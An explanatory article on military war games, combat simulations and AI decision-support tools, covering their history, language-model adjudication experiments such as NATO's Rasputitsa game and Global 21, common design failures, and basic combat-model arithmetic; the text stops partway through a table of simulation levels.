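# Military war simulation and the risks of AI in national-security decision support

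## What war games, combat simulations and decision-support systems are

Military war simulation means working through a conflict without fighting it. Armed forces use it to test plans, choose weapons and train commanders. For more than a century they did this with maps, dice and umpires. They began adding computers in the 1950s and artificial intelligence (AI) in the last few years. AI now helps run games, play the opponent and advise officers during live operations.

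Four kinds of tool come up often: war games, combat simulations, exercises and decision-support systems. People, including soldiers, sometimes confuse the names. The tools differ in who or what makes the decisions while they are running and in whether the events are real.

### Telling the four apart

A war game is a structured contest in which people make decisions for opposing sides in an imaginary war and see the consequences. By convention, one's own side is Blue and the opponent is Red. Adjudication is the job of deciding what happens as a result of the players' moves, using expert judgement, rules or a computer model.

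The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says that no single definition of a war game is generally accepted. It does not adopt NATO's formal definition, "a simulation of a military operation, by whatever means", because that leaves out the players' decisions, which are central to its own definition. NATO's own wargaming handbook also bases its definition on players making decisions, and includes friction from the game's rules and feedback on the results. A war game does not need exactly two sides. Peter Perla, who wrote *The Art of Wargaming* (1990), first referred to "opposing sides" but had dropped the phrase by 2007, as the Naval Postgraduate School notes in its collection of definitions. Both of his definitions exclude the use of actual forces.

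A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates how forces move, find each other and suffer losses under stated assumptions. It runs without human decisions, following rules that analysts wrote months earlier. The enemy commander, for example, may be a single line of code that withdraws the force at 30% losses.

In an exercise, people move real troops, ships and aircraft against a pretend enemy. *Defense Analysis* (2023), an audit of Pentagon war gaming by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, distinguishes war games from exercises because war games don't move actual forces.

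A decision-support system is software that gathers or ranks information, makes forecasts, or recommends actions for a person who formally makes the decision. These systems deal with real events. US commands, for example, use the Maven Smart System to bring together sensor data and pick out possible targets. Such software need not contain AI, but much of it now does. The legal definition of AI in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. § 9401*) covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans set, and decision support includes the first two of these.

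| Tool | Who or what decides | Are the events real? | What the decision-maker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | Players on each side | No | Reasons, surprises, new questions |
| Combat simulation | Rules that analysts wrote beforehand | No | Numbers, with a spread |
| Exercise | Commanders and crews | The movements are, the enemy is not | Measured performance and practised people |
| Decision-support system | A commander, with software advising | Yes | Alerts, forecasts, ranked options |

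Writers for CIMSEC, a maritime-security think tank, have complained that too many people in the Pentagon mistake war games for computer-based combat simulations. The two are easy to confuse because many war games include a simulation. At one game at the US Naval War College, according to NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and weapon systems, a small team of analysts rushed to evaluate 30 to 40 scenarios in time for the umpires to rule. The computer supplied the adjudication, but without players the exercise would not have been a war game.

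### One island, four ways

Suppose Blue has promised to defend an allied island 150 kilometres from Red's coast. (The island and its numbers are invented.) Blue's staff has two courses of action, the military term for plans that a staff compares before the commander chooses one. Blue can keep its fighters in concrete shelters at one large base, or scatter them over six small airstrips.

The staff begins with a war game, with Blue's team in one room and Red's in another. Blue expects a landing, but Red's player lands nobody and instead announces that her coastguard will inspect every ship bound for the island. Blue's team spends an hour arguing over whether firing on a coastguard cutter would start the war, and by the end the choice between shelters and airstrips looks less urgent than the question of who may give permission to shoot. War games typically raise questions like this one. The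 UK Ministry of Defence warns that a war game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable, and that other players, given the same start, would choose differently.

A combat simulation comes next, and it takes the landing as given. Blue has 60 anti-ship missiles. If each has a 30% chance of hitting, Blue scores 18 hits on average, and the computer can repeat the battle thousands of times to find how much the total varies around 18. If 15 hits would break up the landing, Blue usually holds the island. If the chance of hitting is 20% instead, the average falls to 12 and Blue usually loses the island. The program cannot determine which percentage is right. The coastguard blockade will also never appear in the output, because no analyst wrote it into the rules.

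Then Blue runs an exercise and flies a squadron to the airstrips. The fuel trucks turn out to be too heavy for a bridge on the only road, a problem no one in the game had considered. Refuelling takes three hours instead of the one hour assumed in the simulation.

Two years later, satellites show real ships loading in Red's ports. A decision-support system combines the images with port records and radio intercepts, estimates a 70% chance of a landing within the week, and recommends scattering the fighters immediately as its top option. The commander has forty minutes to decide and, unlike in the game, the simulation or the exercise, cannot try again. Red may read the scattering as preparation for an attack.

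### Where the tools enter defence planning

War planning is the oldest use of war games. According to GAO, US joint planning doctrine has staffs war-game the courses of action that may go into an operational plan. In 1905, Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game for the British Army on a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time France would have fallen. The UK Ministry of Defence credits the game with reworked mobilisation plans and, in part, with Germany's failure in the first campaign of 1914. Some of this credit is generous. The ministry also lists the Entente Cordiale with France among the results, but the two countries signed it in April 1904, the year before the game. The shipping figures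 are better evidence of the game's value because they exposed an error that anyone could then check.

Force design and budgeting have longer timescales and involve far more money. In May 2022, GAO's auditors observed a US Navy game with more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations, which the Navy meant to use in planning how to supply a dispersed fleet. Such games inform the formal requirements for equipment, which in turn inform spending. A commentary in the defence journal War on the Rocks called games an insufficient basis on their own for designing an entire force. The other analysis used in force design has also had problems. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) reported that the armed services' force-structure studies largely supported the status quo, as one might expect when each service studies its own future, and that senior leaders had no way to compare options.

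Training games are meant to develop their players. In 1966, Francis McHugh of the Naval War College advised that a game should aim mainly either to give commanders experience in making decisions or to give them information for a decision, and the UK Ministry of Defence still repeats this advice. A training game can succeed even if analysts would not rely on its scenario.

Decision-support systems are used mainly in live operations, but war games have also been used to support them. From 1942 to 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit gamed German submarine attacks on convoys while such attacks were still happening. Players commanding the escorts saw the board through a screen that limited their view to roughly what a captain could see at night. The first games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of firing from outside the convoy,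 which proved correct.

### From Kriegsspiel to computer models

Modern war gaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reisswitz and his son wrote rules for moving troops on a map and called the game Kriegsspiel, "war game". In 1824 they showed it to General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff. He declared, "This is not a game! This is training for war!" and recommended it to the whole army. Other countries copied it.

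A writer for CIMSEC recounts that wargaming began at the US Naval War College in 1887, where Lieutenant William McCarty Little built a curriculum around it. Little attributed the method's power to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Between the world wars, the college gamed a war with Japan many times, and the Navy tested related ideas at sea in annual manoeuvres called the Fleet Problems. The UK Ministry of Defence counts these as "live wargames", but by the test above they were exercises because real ships sailed. The college used the results of bombing accuracy trials at sea in its game rules, and those rules in turn improved the umpiring at sea.

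Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet, told the Naval War College after the war that nothing about the fighting had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. The remark is often quoted, but it was a victor's compliment to his old school, and the range of Japan's Long Lance torpedo also surprised the US Navy in 1942. It is easier to believe the more modest claim that years of gaming had got officers used to plans going wrong.

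After 1945, calculation became the more prestigious method. At RAND, a research corporation that grew out of an Air Force project, mathematicians and economists worked out how different bomber forces and bases would fare under Soviet attack. In the 1950s, the US Army's Operations Research Office built CARMONETTE, one of the first computer simulations of ground combat. Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961 and brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon, where numerical comparisons of forces became standard in budget arguments. By the 1980s, RAND's Strategy Assessment Center had programs that followed hand-written rules and could play the US and Soviet sides with little or no human involvement. These programs are the closest predecessors of today's AI players.

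War gaming with human players declined, which the UK Ministry of Defence blames partly on the perceived success of operations research. The ministry also describes Cold War games as formulaic. A slide deck from CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, also describes gaming being sidelined. The field used to be called "MS&G", for models, simulations and games, but the Pentagon then set up a modelling and simulation office whose name left out games. Gaming began to revive in 2015, when the US deputy secretary of defense issued memoranda to reinvigorate it.

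### What a language model does

The AI recently introduced into this work is mostly language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. In training, a computer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts real text well. Developers then train it further on good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions.

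Given the prompt "Red's fleet has left port. Blue should", a model might assign a 50% probability to "wait", 30% to "disperse" and 20% to "strike". Over ten runs, it would choose "strike" about twice. The model builds the rest of its answer on the chosen word and gives reasons for it, so two runs that first differ by a single word can end in opposite recommendations, both fluently written.

Developers can make the draw more or less random with a setting called the temperature, *T*. If a token has score *s*, its probability is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). The probabilities in the example above are for *T* = 1. Lowering *T* to 0.5 raises "wait" to 66% and reduces "strike" to 11%, while raising *T* to 2 increases "strike" to 26%. Near zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring token. Answers can still vary in practice, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change which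 token ranks first when scores are close, and because companies update models without changing their names.

A physics-based combat model stores a missile's range as a number with a unit, which an analyst can find and change to see the effect. The model should produce the same battle each time it runs with the same inputs and random seed. A language model has no such entry for the missile's range. Its output may contain the correct range or an equally fluent wrong one, and a small change in the prompt's wording can alter the advice.

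Combat simulations and language models may both use random draws, but for different purposes. In a simulation, a draw represents chance in battle, with odds that an analyst took from tests or estimated. A language model uses draws to choose words. If it recommends a strike in 20 of 100 runs, that rate describes how the model responds to the prompt, and it would be a mistake to read it as a 20% chance that a real commander would strike.

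Language models are still attractive for war games because they draw on an enormous written record of how people argue, bluff and back down. Combat models have always been better at representing physical effects than human decisions. As a contributor to Marine Corps University's *Forging Wargamers* remarks, a very good model of how a ball moves tells us very little about soccer. Designers can also combine the two, with a language model writing Red's orders and a combat model computing the losses, but they need to test whether the orders resemble what a real Red would do.

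### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the existing statutory definition of "artificial intelligence". The president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

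The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, that only Congress can alter the legal definition, and that agencies may leave old contracts and regulations as they are. Some agencies had begun switching terms by then. In late November, Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would also make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details.

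The new name can confuse readers because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. Schwartz (2026) observed in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* that not everyone thinks the industry needs the new name. The label's use in an official US document is not evidence of a system's ability. A modest program that ranks supply routes could be called "AI" in its contract and "SI" in the agency's next report.

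### How the work can fail

If the commander in the island example scatters the fighters and that turns out to be a bad decision, the model may have been wrong. The 30% hit rate may have come from trials in calm weather against targets that did not shoot back, or the forecast of a landing may have relied on a pattern from earlier crises that Red no longer follows.

People may also have misread the result of an adequate model. For example, a staff officer may have shortened "Blue holds the island in most runs, if the landing comes and the hit rate is 30%" to "Blue holds the island", and the commander, with only forty minutes to spare, may not have asked about the conditions.

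The remaining possibility is that Red's hackers broke into the port records and added false entries showing a dozen ships being loaded. The software would then have ranked the options correctly for a situation that did not exist.

The commander would see much the same screen in all three cases, but the remedies have little in common: testing models against evidence, changing how staffs present and question results, and protecting the data and software from an enemy trying to corrupt them.

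## Choosing the question, the format and the jobs given to AI

Asking the wrong question, or choosing a format that can't answer it, can do as much damage as a wrong hit rate, a misread result or a false report once the game or model is running. Designers have to settle the question, the type of game, the number of plays, the length of each turn and the method of adjudication, roughly in that order, because each choice limits the next. AI has made some of the later work easy, including drafting scenarios, ruling on moves and writing up notes, which tempts designers to start from the software and work back to the question.

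### The question

Suppose Blue's commander in the island example asks whether 60 anti-ship missiles are enough. Answering this doesn't require a war game. At a 30% hit rate, 15 hits take 50 missiles on average, and a combat simulation can estimate how much that number varies. A war game is better suited to asking whether Red would still attempt a landing after seeing Blue buy the missiles, because the answer could depend on who commands Red.

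The sponsor (the official who requests a game and usually pays for it) may not ask the right question at first. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), a practitioner writes that the question in the first meeting usually isn't the one that matters, and that the real one tends to come out later, over a coffee. One easy precaution, listed in Turn Zero's *AI can run all 50 Structured Analytical Techniques* (2026), is to write down the assumptions behind the question, the scenario and the model, then rate each for confidence and for how much it would matter if it were wrong. Blue's staff would have had to write "Red will land troops" on that list, and someone might then have thought of a blockade before Red's player did.

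### Teaching, exploratory and analytic games

| Type | What the designers look for | What a result can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | What the players learned | A claim that the game works as a lesson | A claim about the war in the scenario |
| Exploratory | Surprises, disagreements, missing information | A claim that something could happen, and a list of things to study | A claim about how often it would happen |
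| Analytic | Choices and outcomes under stated conditions | A comparison between conditions, given enough plays | A forecast, or a purchase on the strength of one game |

*Educational Wargaming* describes a teaching game that students at the US Marine Corps' Command and Staff College designed about Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise of November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The programme assessed the game by what the students learned. If every class started a nuclear war by mistake, the instructors would learn something about their students or their rules, but nothing about how likely nuclear war was in 1983.

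Exploratory games are useful when nobody yet understands the problem well enough to measure anything. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* advises designers to identify the points on which players disagree and preserve them for later research. This is hard because a closing briefing tends to focus on points of agreement. In the island game, the hour that Blue's team spent arguing over the coastguard cutter was probably the most valuable, but a summary could easily reduce it to "the team discussed rules of engagement".

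Analytic games cause the most trouble because their results look most like evidence. Defence officials told GAO that a single game should never justify a major decision and that games can't tell leaders which weapons to buy or how many. The joint staff's planning guidance, which GAO quotes, gives games a larger role. It states that war gaming and experimentation provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". This refers to the combined results of many games and experiments, but an official with a budget to defend may read it as support for relying on one favourable game.

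Charles Gehrke argues in the Naval War College Review (2026) that institutions have judged war games for more than a century as forecasts, decision aids or proof, and that games are structurally unsuited to all three. The naval commentator CDR Salamander quotes him with approval in a 2026 blog post, *The Use and Abuse of War Games*. In his title, Gehrke says that games teach people to recognise threats. He is right about forecasts, but a game can still be good evidence about the reasons people give for a choice, and repeated games can show whether changing one condition changes what players do.

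### How many plays

If Blue plays the island game once and holds the island, it has learned very little about how often it would hold. Let *p* be the chance that Blue loses any one play. The chance of winning *n* plays in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that a clean run of wins leaves reasonably open:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

One win is compatible with a chance of losing as high as 95%. Three wins in three plays lower that limit to 63%, and 24 wins in 24 plays lower it to about 12%. These limits assume that the plays are independent and the conditions identical, and *p* is only the chance of losing the game. More plays make the estimate of *p* more precise, but they don't correct errors in the game's rules.

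Designers also want to vary the conditions, which takes up some of the same limited number of plays. Five yes-or-no assumptions make 32 combinations, and playing each one even once would take more time than most sponsors will fund. Designers usually compromise by playing a base case with the most likely values, plus excursions that change one or two assumptions.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reported on 24 plays of the game. A reporter who watched one session described the setup in the Military Times article *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*. Retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials gathered around conference tables. One room held two maps of the Pacific,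 one with the American view and one with the Chinese view. Another room held a detailed map of Taiwan with Chinese troops already ashore.

Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) summarised the scenarios' outcomes as ranging from a quick Chinese defeat to a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. In most scenarios, the United States, Taiwan and Japan together defeated the landing. CSIS put the losses at dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of American and allied servicemembers.

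Comparing the scenarios is more useful than calculating the defenders' win rate across all 24 plays. The comparisons show which assumptions the defence depends on, above all American intervention, and a reader who rejects an assumption can look at the plays without it. The win rate is not the probability of saving Taiwan, because the designers decided how many times to play each scenario. Only one version had Taiwan fighting alone, and China won it. If CSIS had played that version ten more times, China's share of the victories would probably have jumped, even with no change in the Pacific.

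Repeating a game also can't show what would happen in a scenario it leaves out. All 24 games began with an invasion, so running more of them would not have shown how a blockade might escalate. CSIS later ran 26 games about a blockade, and its report *Lights Out?* concluded that a blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain and could lead to a large-scale war.

Armed forces have also begun to use repeated play. The U.S. Naval War College's *U.S. Naval Forces Europe & Africa Launches Euro-Atlantic War Game 2026* describes a design that allows comparison across several dozen runs, whereas an older game might have relied on one large event.

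### Turns and adjudication

A turn is the stretch of simulated time between one set of decisions and the next. A 30-day war played in 24-hour turns needs 30 rounds of orders and rulings. At two rounds a day, that keeps the players away from their jobs for three working weeks. Three-day turns cut this to one week, but a captain whose convoy comes under attack on the first afternoon can't react until the third evening. Somebody has to decide what the captain would have done in the meantime.

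GAO found that some Pentagon games used panels of experts to rule on moves, while others used chance or tables of fixed probabilities. Experts can rule on a move that no one foresaw, such as a coastguard inspection. But they can also be inconsistent, defer to the most senior person in the room, or lack the knowledge they need. GAO heard of one research centre that couldn't properly rule on players' moves because it lacked knowledge of certain underwater capabilities. Tables apply the same odds to everyone, and players can inspect them. A combat simulation can track far more interactions than experts or tables can, but few people in the room can tell why it produced a given result.

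### Millennium Challenge 2002

US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge in July and August 2002 to try out new concepts for fast, networked warfare. It involved about 13,500 people and had a budget of about $250 million. It combined a computer-assisted war game with manoeuvres by real units, so it was both a war game and an exercise in the terms used here. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf.

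When Blue issued an ultimatum, Van Riper struck first, attacking the fleet with cruise missiles and swarms of small boats. He sent his orders by motorcycle courier, so Blue couldn't intercept them. In the simulation, Blue lost 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers restored the fleet and continued the event.

Van Riper's main objection was that the controllers then told Red to switch on air-defence radars where Blue could destroy them and stopped Red from firing on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops. He quit directing Red partway through and complained that the command would claim to have validated concepts it had not tested. Several writers have since taken his side, and War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* calls the event "this famously failed wargame".

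The organisers denied rigging the exercise. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that stopping after an early defeat would have lost nearly two weeks of experiments. Thousands of real troops were scheduled for parachute drops and landings at fixed times, and these could not go ahead without a Blue fleet. Officers also said artificial conditions had put Blue's ships closer to shore than an admiral would have taken them. In its own final report, which became public years later, the command conceded that controllers had constrained Red to the point that the ending was scripted, which ensured a Blue victory.

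The restart seems defensible, because controllers who find a weakness early can record it, reset the game and look for others. But once Red could no longer defend itself freely, the remaining days could show only whether Blue's units could carry out their plan, not whether it would work against an enemy. The controllers treated the sinking of the fleet as an interruption, but it was the part most worth replaying, with the ships further out to see if the result held.

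### What GAO found in the Pentagon

Other war games face pressures like those on Joint Forces Command in 2002. Officials and contractors told GAO that all war games are vulnerable to bias to some degree, for instance through unrealistic assumptions or a design that leads to a foregone conclusion. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps' war-gaming laboratory said they could resist a sponsor's pressure because they are outside the sponsor's chain of command. Other in-house teams have less protection and may be reluctant to embarrass their own leaders.

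Contractors have a financial reason to please their clients. One combatant command (a headquarters responsible for US operations in a region or a field such as space) told GAO that a game run by an aerospace company left it wondering whether the company was using the game to promote systems it sold. Officials from several organisations preferred government-owned software because they can see how it produces its results.

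The department depends on outside providers partly because it can't meet demand itself. The Naval War College could accept only about 40% of the requests it received, and eight of the 11 combatant commands said they lacked the resources for the games they needed. Outside providers often have trouble getting classified data, which officials said can make outcomes less realistic.

Record-keeping was also poor. The Pentagon had set up a central repository of war games in 2015, but most organisations didn't have to use it. Some service officials had never heard of it, and others wrongly believed it was no longer maintained. This undermines the case for treating games as a body of research, because an analyst who gets a surprising result can't easily find out whether another service has already got the same result or the opposite one.

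The Pentagon accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations in 2023. GAO's tracking page still lists seven as open, including those on shared data, a common calendar and the risks of outside providers. The three closed recommendations concern education and qualifications in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force.

CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), a commentary from another Washington think tank, argued that uncoordinated effort had produced many reports based on bad data and institutional or personal bias. A new centre might help with the data, but it would do less to stop two participants from leaving the same game with different lessons. Becca Wasser, then head of CNAS's gaming lab, raised that problem in Gordon's *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*. She recommends always pairing a game's results with other research.

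### What AI does besides play

A language model can act as a player, which raises the separate problem of how AI players escalate. It can also do at least four jobs other than playing.

Writing scenarios is probably the easiest job to give to AI. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, multinational staff at a NATO scripting event in September 2026 used an AI-enabled environment to develop and coordinate exercise material. A person can read a draft scenario before anyone plays it, so most errors are easy to fix. Omissions are harder to notice. For example, a model that has learned from thousands of articles about island invasions may well open every draft with an invasion and leave out other ways a conflict could start.

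Translating orders means turning what a player writes into inputs that a combat model can run. Suppose Blue's player writes, "Shadow the cutters and keep them off the merchant ships, but don't fire first." The combat model needs each ship's name, course, speed, distance from the cutters and the conditions under which it may shoot. A language model can fill in these details within seconds, but the player never gave a distance. If the language model supplies 200 metres, the combat model may calculate a collision, and Blue's team will end up discussing a mistake that no human made. A safer program would leave the distance blank and ask the player for it.

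An AI adjudicator goes further and decides what happens. In Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, a player describes leading the United States through a zombie outbreak. He submitted a $3 trillion stimulus package and a presidential podcast appearance as a single action. Combat tables don't cover such a move, but a language model can rule on it at once. Because a second run may produce the opposite ruling, umpires can ask for several rulings on the same move and decide the matter themselves when the rulings differ.

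The remaining job is analysing records, which covers transcribing discussions, sorting notes and drafting findings. Turn Zero would let AI do much of this but keep people responsible for preserving the awkward moments and separating real insights from artefacts of the rules. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* reports William Marcellino's fear that the line between war gaming and modelling is disappearing as AI comes in. His concern is reasonable, because a game in which software gives all the orders has no human players.

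### Frontlines of Rasputitsa

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tried several of these jobs in a single experiment on 28 November 2025. *From Strategy to Code* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) describes it as the centre's first AI-enabled war game. The staff assessed how well language models could adjudicate by the rules, help players, run a faction alone and generate scenarios.

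They began by having AI play a complete game without people. The story was coherent, but the models made what the centre calls critical procedural failures. A coherent story makes such failures harder to notice, for example when a brigade has moved twice. In the next phase, people played with AI support. The models taught the rules well but were less accurate at carrying them out.

The staff then rewrote the rules in structured formats and schemas. A schema is a template that fixes which entries a record must contain and which values are allowed. "Units move more slowly in mud" might become a record listing the terrain, the unit type and a maximum move of four hexes. Ordinary software can then reject a move of five. When people played again, the centre saw significant improvements in rule-following and in the clarity of rulings.

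The result is plausible and useful to designers, though the announcement gives no error rates. Part of the improvement may have come from practice, because the people had already worked with the models by the last phase. Giving some groups the structured rules first would have made the test stronger. Better compliance with the rules also does not show whether the rules resemble war.

### WarMatrix

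The US Air Force first used its WarMatrix system in GE 26, a two-week game that ended on 27 March 2026 at the offices of Systems Planning and Analysis, a defence contractor in Virginia. The game examined concepts, capabilities and force design. In *Air Force Completes GE 26 Wargame, Debuts WarMatrix Platform*, Jamison (2026) describes WarMatrix as software that connects existing models, data and workflows, uses AI to speed up analysis, and records key decisions with the evidence behind them. Physics-based models and simulations informed the adjudication, but people were supposed to make the judgements.

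More than 150 participants took about two weeks to complete just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of imaginary war, so the game ran slower than real time. Stassis reported for Military Times that at the end of 2025 the Air Force was looking for technology that could run simulations 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed, a day of war takes less than nine seconds. Faster models can shorten the wait for a ruling, but participants spend most of a game like this one thinking, arguing and writing orders, and the sponsor is paying for those hours.

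The Air Force says WarMatrix made the game more traceable and allowed faster scenario development. If the records are as good as it claims and other organisations can read them, they could ease some of the problems GAO found. So far, the claims come from the service that built the system and describe its first use.

### Global 21

The fullest account of AI and simulation in a large game comes from people who helped run Global 21, which the Naval War College hosted in 2026 for the commander of the US Pacific Fleet. The game had over 700 participants and lasted nine days of 20 hours each. The college calls it the largest and most sophisticated game in its history. An earlier game in the series, Global 14, involved more than 475 people, according to Defense One (2021).

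Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (2026), describe two additions. Virtual Wizard, a suite of simulation tools new to major games, helped to adjudicate how each side found, located and tracked some of the ships at sea. MAGE, the Multi-Agent Generative Engine, came from the Air Force Wargaming Institute and helped with analysis while the game was still going on. (They follow the new official usage and write "SI tools".)

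Virtual Wizard disrupted the timetable. In the college's traditional games, players write orders, adjudicators carry them out, experts decide the results of combat, and everyone gets the outcome at the start of the next turn. The adjudicators usually do their work overnight. Simulations need that time too, and they need people to check the output, sort out strange results and turn the data into a report that players can use. A 20-hour day leaves four hours for this work. In a hypothetical case with modest numbers, five linked models that each take an hour to run and an hour to check would need ten hours.

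A faster computer would not fully solve this, because people also had to make decisions while the models were running. If Blue's destroyer detected an unknown ship, for example, someone had to decide whether to turn towards it or away before the simulation could continue. The organisers therefore kept a few players on duty as "Battle Watch" officers. These officers followed the battle minute by minute instead of playing in turns, and made tactical decisions within the limits of the orders that the commanders had already submitted.

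The models also required more detail than the research question did. Most of the college's games study choices at the level of fleets and campaigns, where a commander might decide to hold the northern approaches and leave the rest to subordinates. A simulation can't run that order without positions, timing, course, speed, formation and the number of missiles in each salvo. The Battle Watch supplied these as well, which made it hard to tell whose decisions the log recorded. If a watch officer fires 12 missiles to keep the simulation running, an analyst reading the log could conclude that the fleet commander favours large salvos. Compton and colleagues assigned several analysts to work out who had made which decision. They also warn that attention to tactical detail can distract from a game's research questions.

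For the AI analysis, the staff fed various streams of game data into MAGE, which proposed findings tied to the game's objectives. They kept these findings separate from the human analysts' and compared the two sets afterwards. This was sensible, since analysts who had seen MAGE's findings might have copied them or argued with them. The staff also tried several language models on the game's secure network.

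The tools had difficulty identifying why an individual player's decision mattered to the campaign, combining information from different sources and of different types, and separating important developments from the background noise of a large battle. These failures probably share a cause, which is that the evidence linking a decision to its effects is scattered. Suppose a Blue commander delays one tanker by six hours, and two days later a carrier group has to slow down for lack of fuel. The order would be a single line in one file, the reason for it a remark in a meeting, and the consequence a position report among thousands. An analyst who was in the meeting could connect them, but software that looks for frequent themes would more likely report that logistics was a major concern, which is true but doesn't explain why the carrier group slowed down.

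Compton and colleagues conclude that the new tools fundamentally change how the college must design, staff and analyse games, because the tools required more computers, specialists, personnel and space. They are more enthusiastic about the tools' promise than their evidence requires. Their experience equally supports the narrower conclusion that a game should include a detailed simulation only if its question depends on one, as Global 21's organisers say theirs did.

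### Signs of a bad design

Compton and colleagues warn about designers who build a game around what their models can process efficiently. Millennium Challenge and GAO's interviews show how a game can drift towards an answer somebody wants. The following signs don't prove that either problem has occurred, but a sponsor who notices one should ask about it before using the result.

- The turn length matches the model's run time, and the designer can't give another reason for it.
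- Players cannot give an order because the software has no field for it. It helps to ask for a list of the orders that staff rejected or rewrote. In the island game, "inspect every ship" might be on it.
- Senior commanders spend their time choosing salvo sizes in a game about whether to fight at all.
- Nobody wrote down beforehand what result would count against the plan or the weapon.
- Controllers tightened the rules on Red after Red did well, and the final report mixes what happened before with what happened after.
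- Red's players come from Blue's own organisation and behave like Blue with different flags.
- The company running the game sells the equipment that did best in it, or owns the software and won't let the sponsor see how it works.
- The report gives one overall win rate for a mixture of scenarios that the designers chose themselves.

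## Building a combat model and calculating its results

Once designers decide that part of a question needs a combat simulation, someone has to build one or adapt an existing one. That means choosing what to represent, gathering data on weapons and forces, writing rules for how units move, find each other and suffer losses, and then running the program many times. The equations for losses are simpler than most outsiders expect. An official who has worked through the two best-known sets by hand, one for gunfire and one for missiles, will find it easier to question a program with thousands of inputs.

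### From a question to a program

In the simplest model of the island example, Blue fires 60 missiles, each with a 30% chance of hitting, and gets the 15 hits it needs in about 84% of runs. This model assumes that Blue finds Red's ships in time.

Suppose the analysts also model the search. At 20 knots, Red's ships need about four hours to cover the 150 kilometres. In each hour, Blue's patrol aircraft has a 40% chance of finding them. If it finds them in the first three hours, Blue has time to fire all 60 missiles, but if it finds them in the fourth, Blue can fire only 30. The aircraft misses them in all of the first three hours 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and 30 missiles almost never score 15 hits. Blue now holds the island in about 66% of runs, with no change to the missiles.

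The new version is better, but it needs more data. The 40% might come from exercises in which aircraft looked for friendly ships that weren't trying very hard to hide. The analysts could also add weather, decoys and crew fatigue, but each addition would require at least one more number that somebody has to measure or guess. Ideally, they would stop when more detail no longer changes the answer to the sponsor's question.

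The work is much slower at full scale. *Improving U.S. Navy Campaign Analyses with Big Data* (Morgan, Schramm and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Navy's assessment office uses the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM) to weigh spending options. The analysts first decide what they need to learn, which reveals gaps in the data early. They take figures on ranges, speeds and capabilities from equipment tests, live exercises and up to 20 models that are more detailed than STORM. Officers and other experts describe what real commanders would do, and programmers turn those descriptions into rules. The finished scenario fills nearly 150 input files.

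Seymour (2014), in *Capturing the Full Potential of the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model (STORM)*, says that a new scenario may take upwards of a year to build, and describes how it runs. Ships, squadrons and satellites follow their orders within the limits of fuel, terrain and weather. When two units could affect each other, an adjudication routine determines whether one detects or damages the other. An intelligence routine turns the detections into a picture of the enemy, and a command routine uses that picture to give the next orders. The picture may be wrong, so a simulated commander can send bombers to an airfield that the enemy has already left.

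During development, simulated campaigns often take an unexpected course. Morgan and colleagues explain that the cause may be chance, poor performance data, a typing error, a missing assumption about how forces operate, or rules that give a commander too few options. Seymour's thesis contains a mistake of this kind. To illustrate a random input, he suggests giving a ship's repair time a uniform distribution with a mean of three hours and a standard deviation of six. That distribution runs from about −7 to +13 hours, so more than a third of the ships would have negative repair times. Such a mistake would be much harder to find in 150 files than in a single sentence.

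### From a single radar to a whole war

The Pentagon sorts its simulations into four levels according to how much they cover and in how much detail.

| Level | What it calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | How one system performs, such as a radar searching for low-flying aircraft | ALARM |
| Engagement | A short fight between a few units, such as two groups of fighters | BRAWLER |
| Mission | Hours of action by many units with one objective, such as an air raid | AFSIM |
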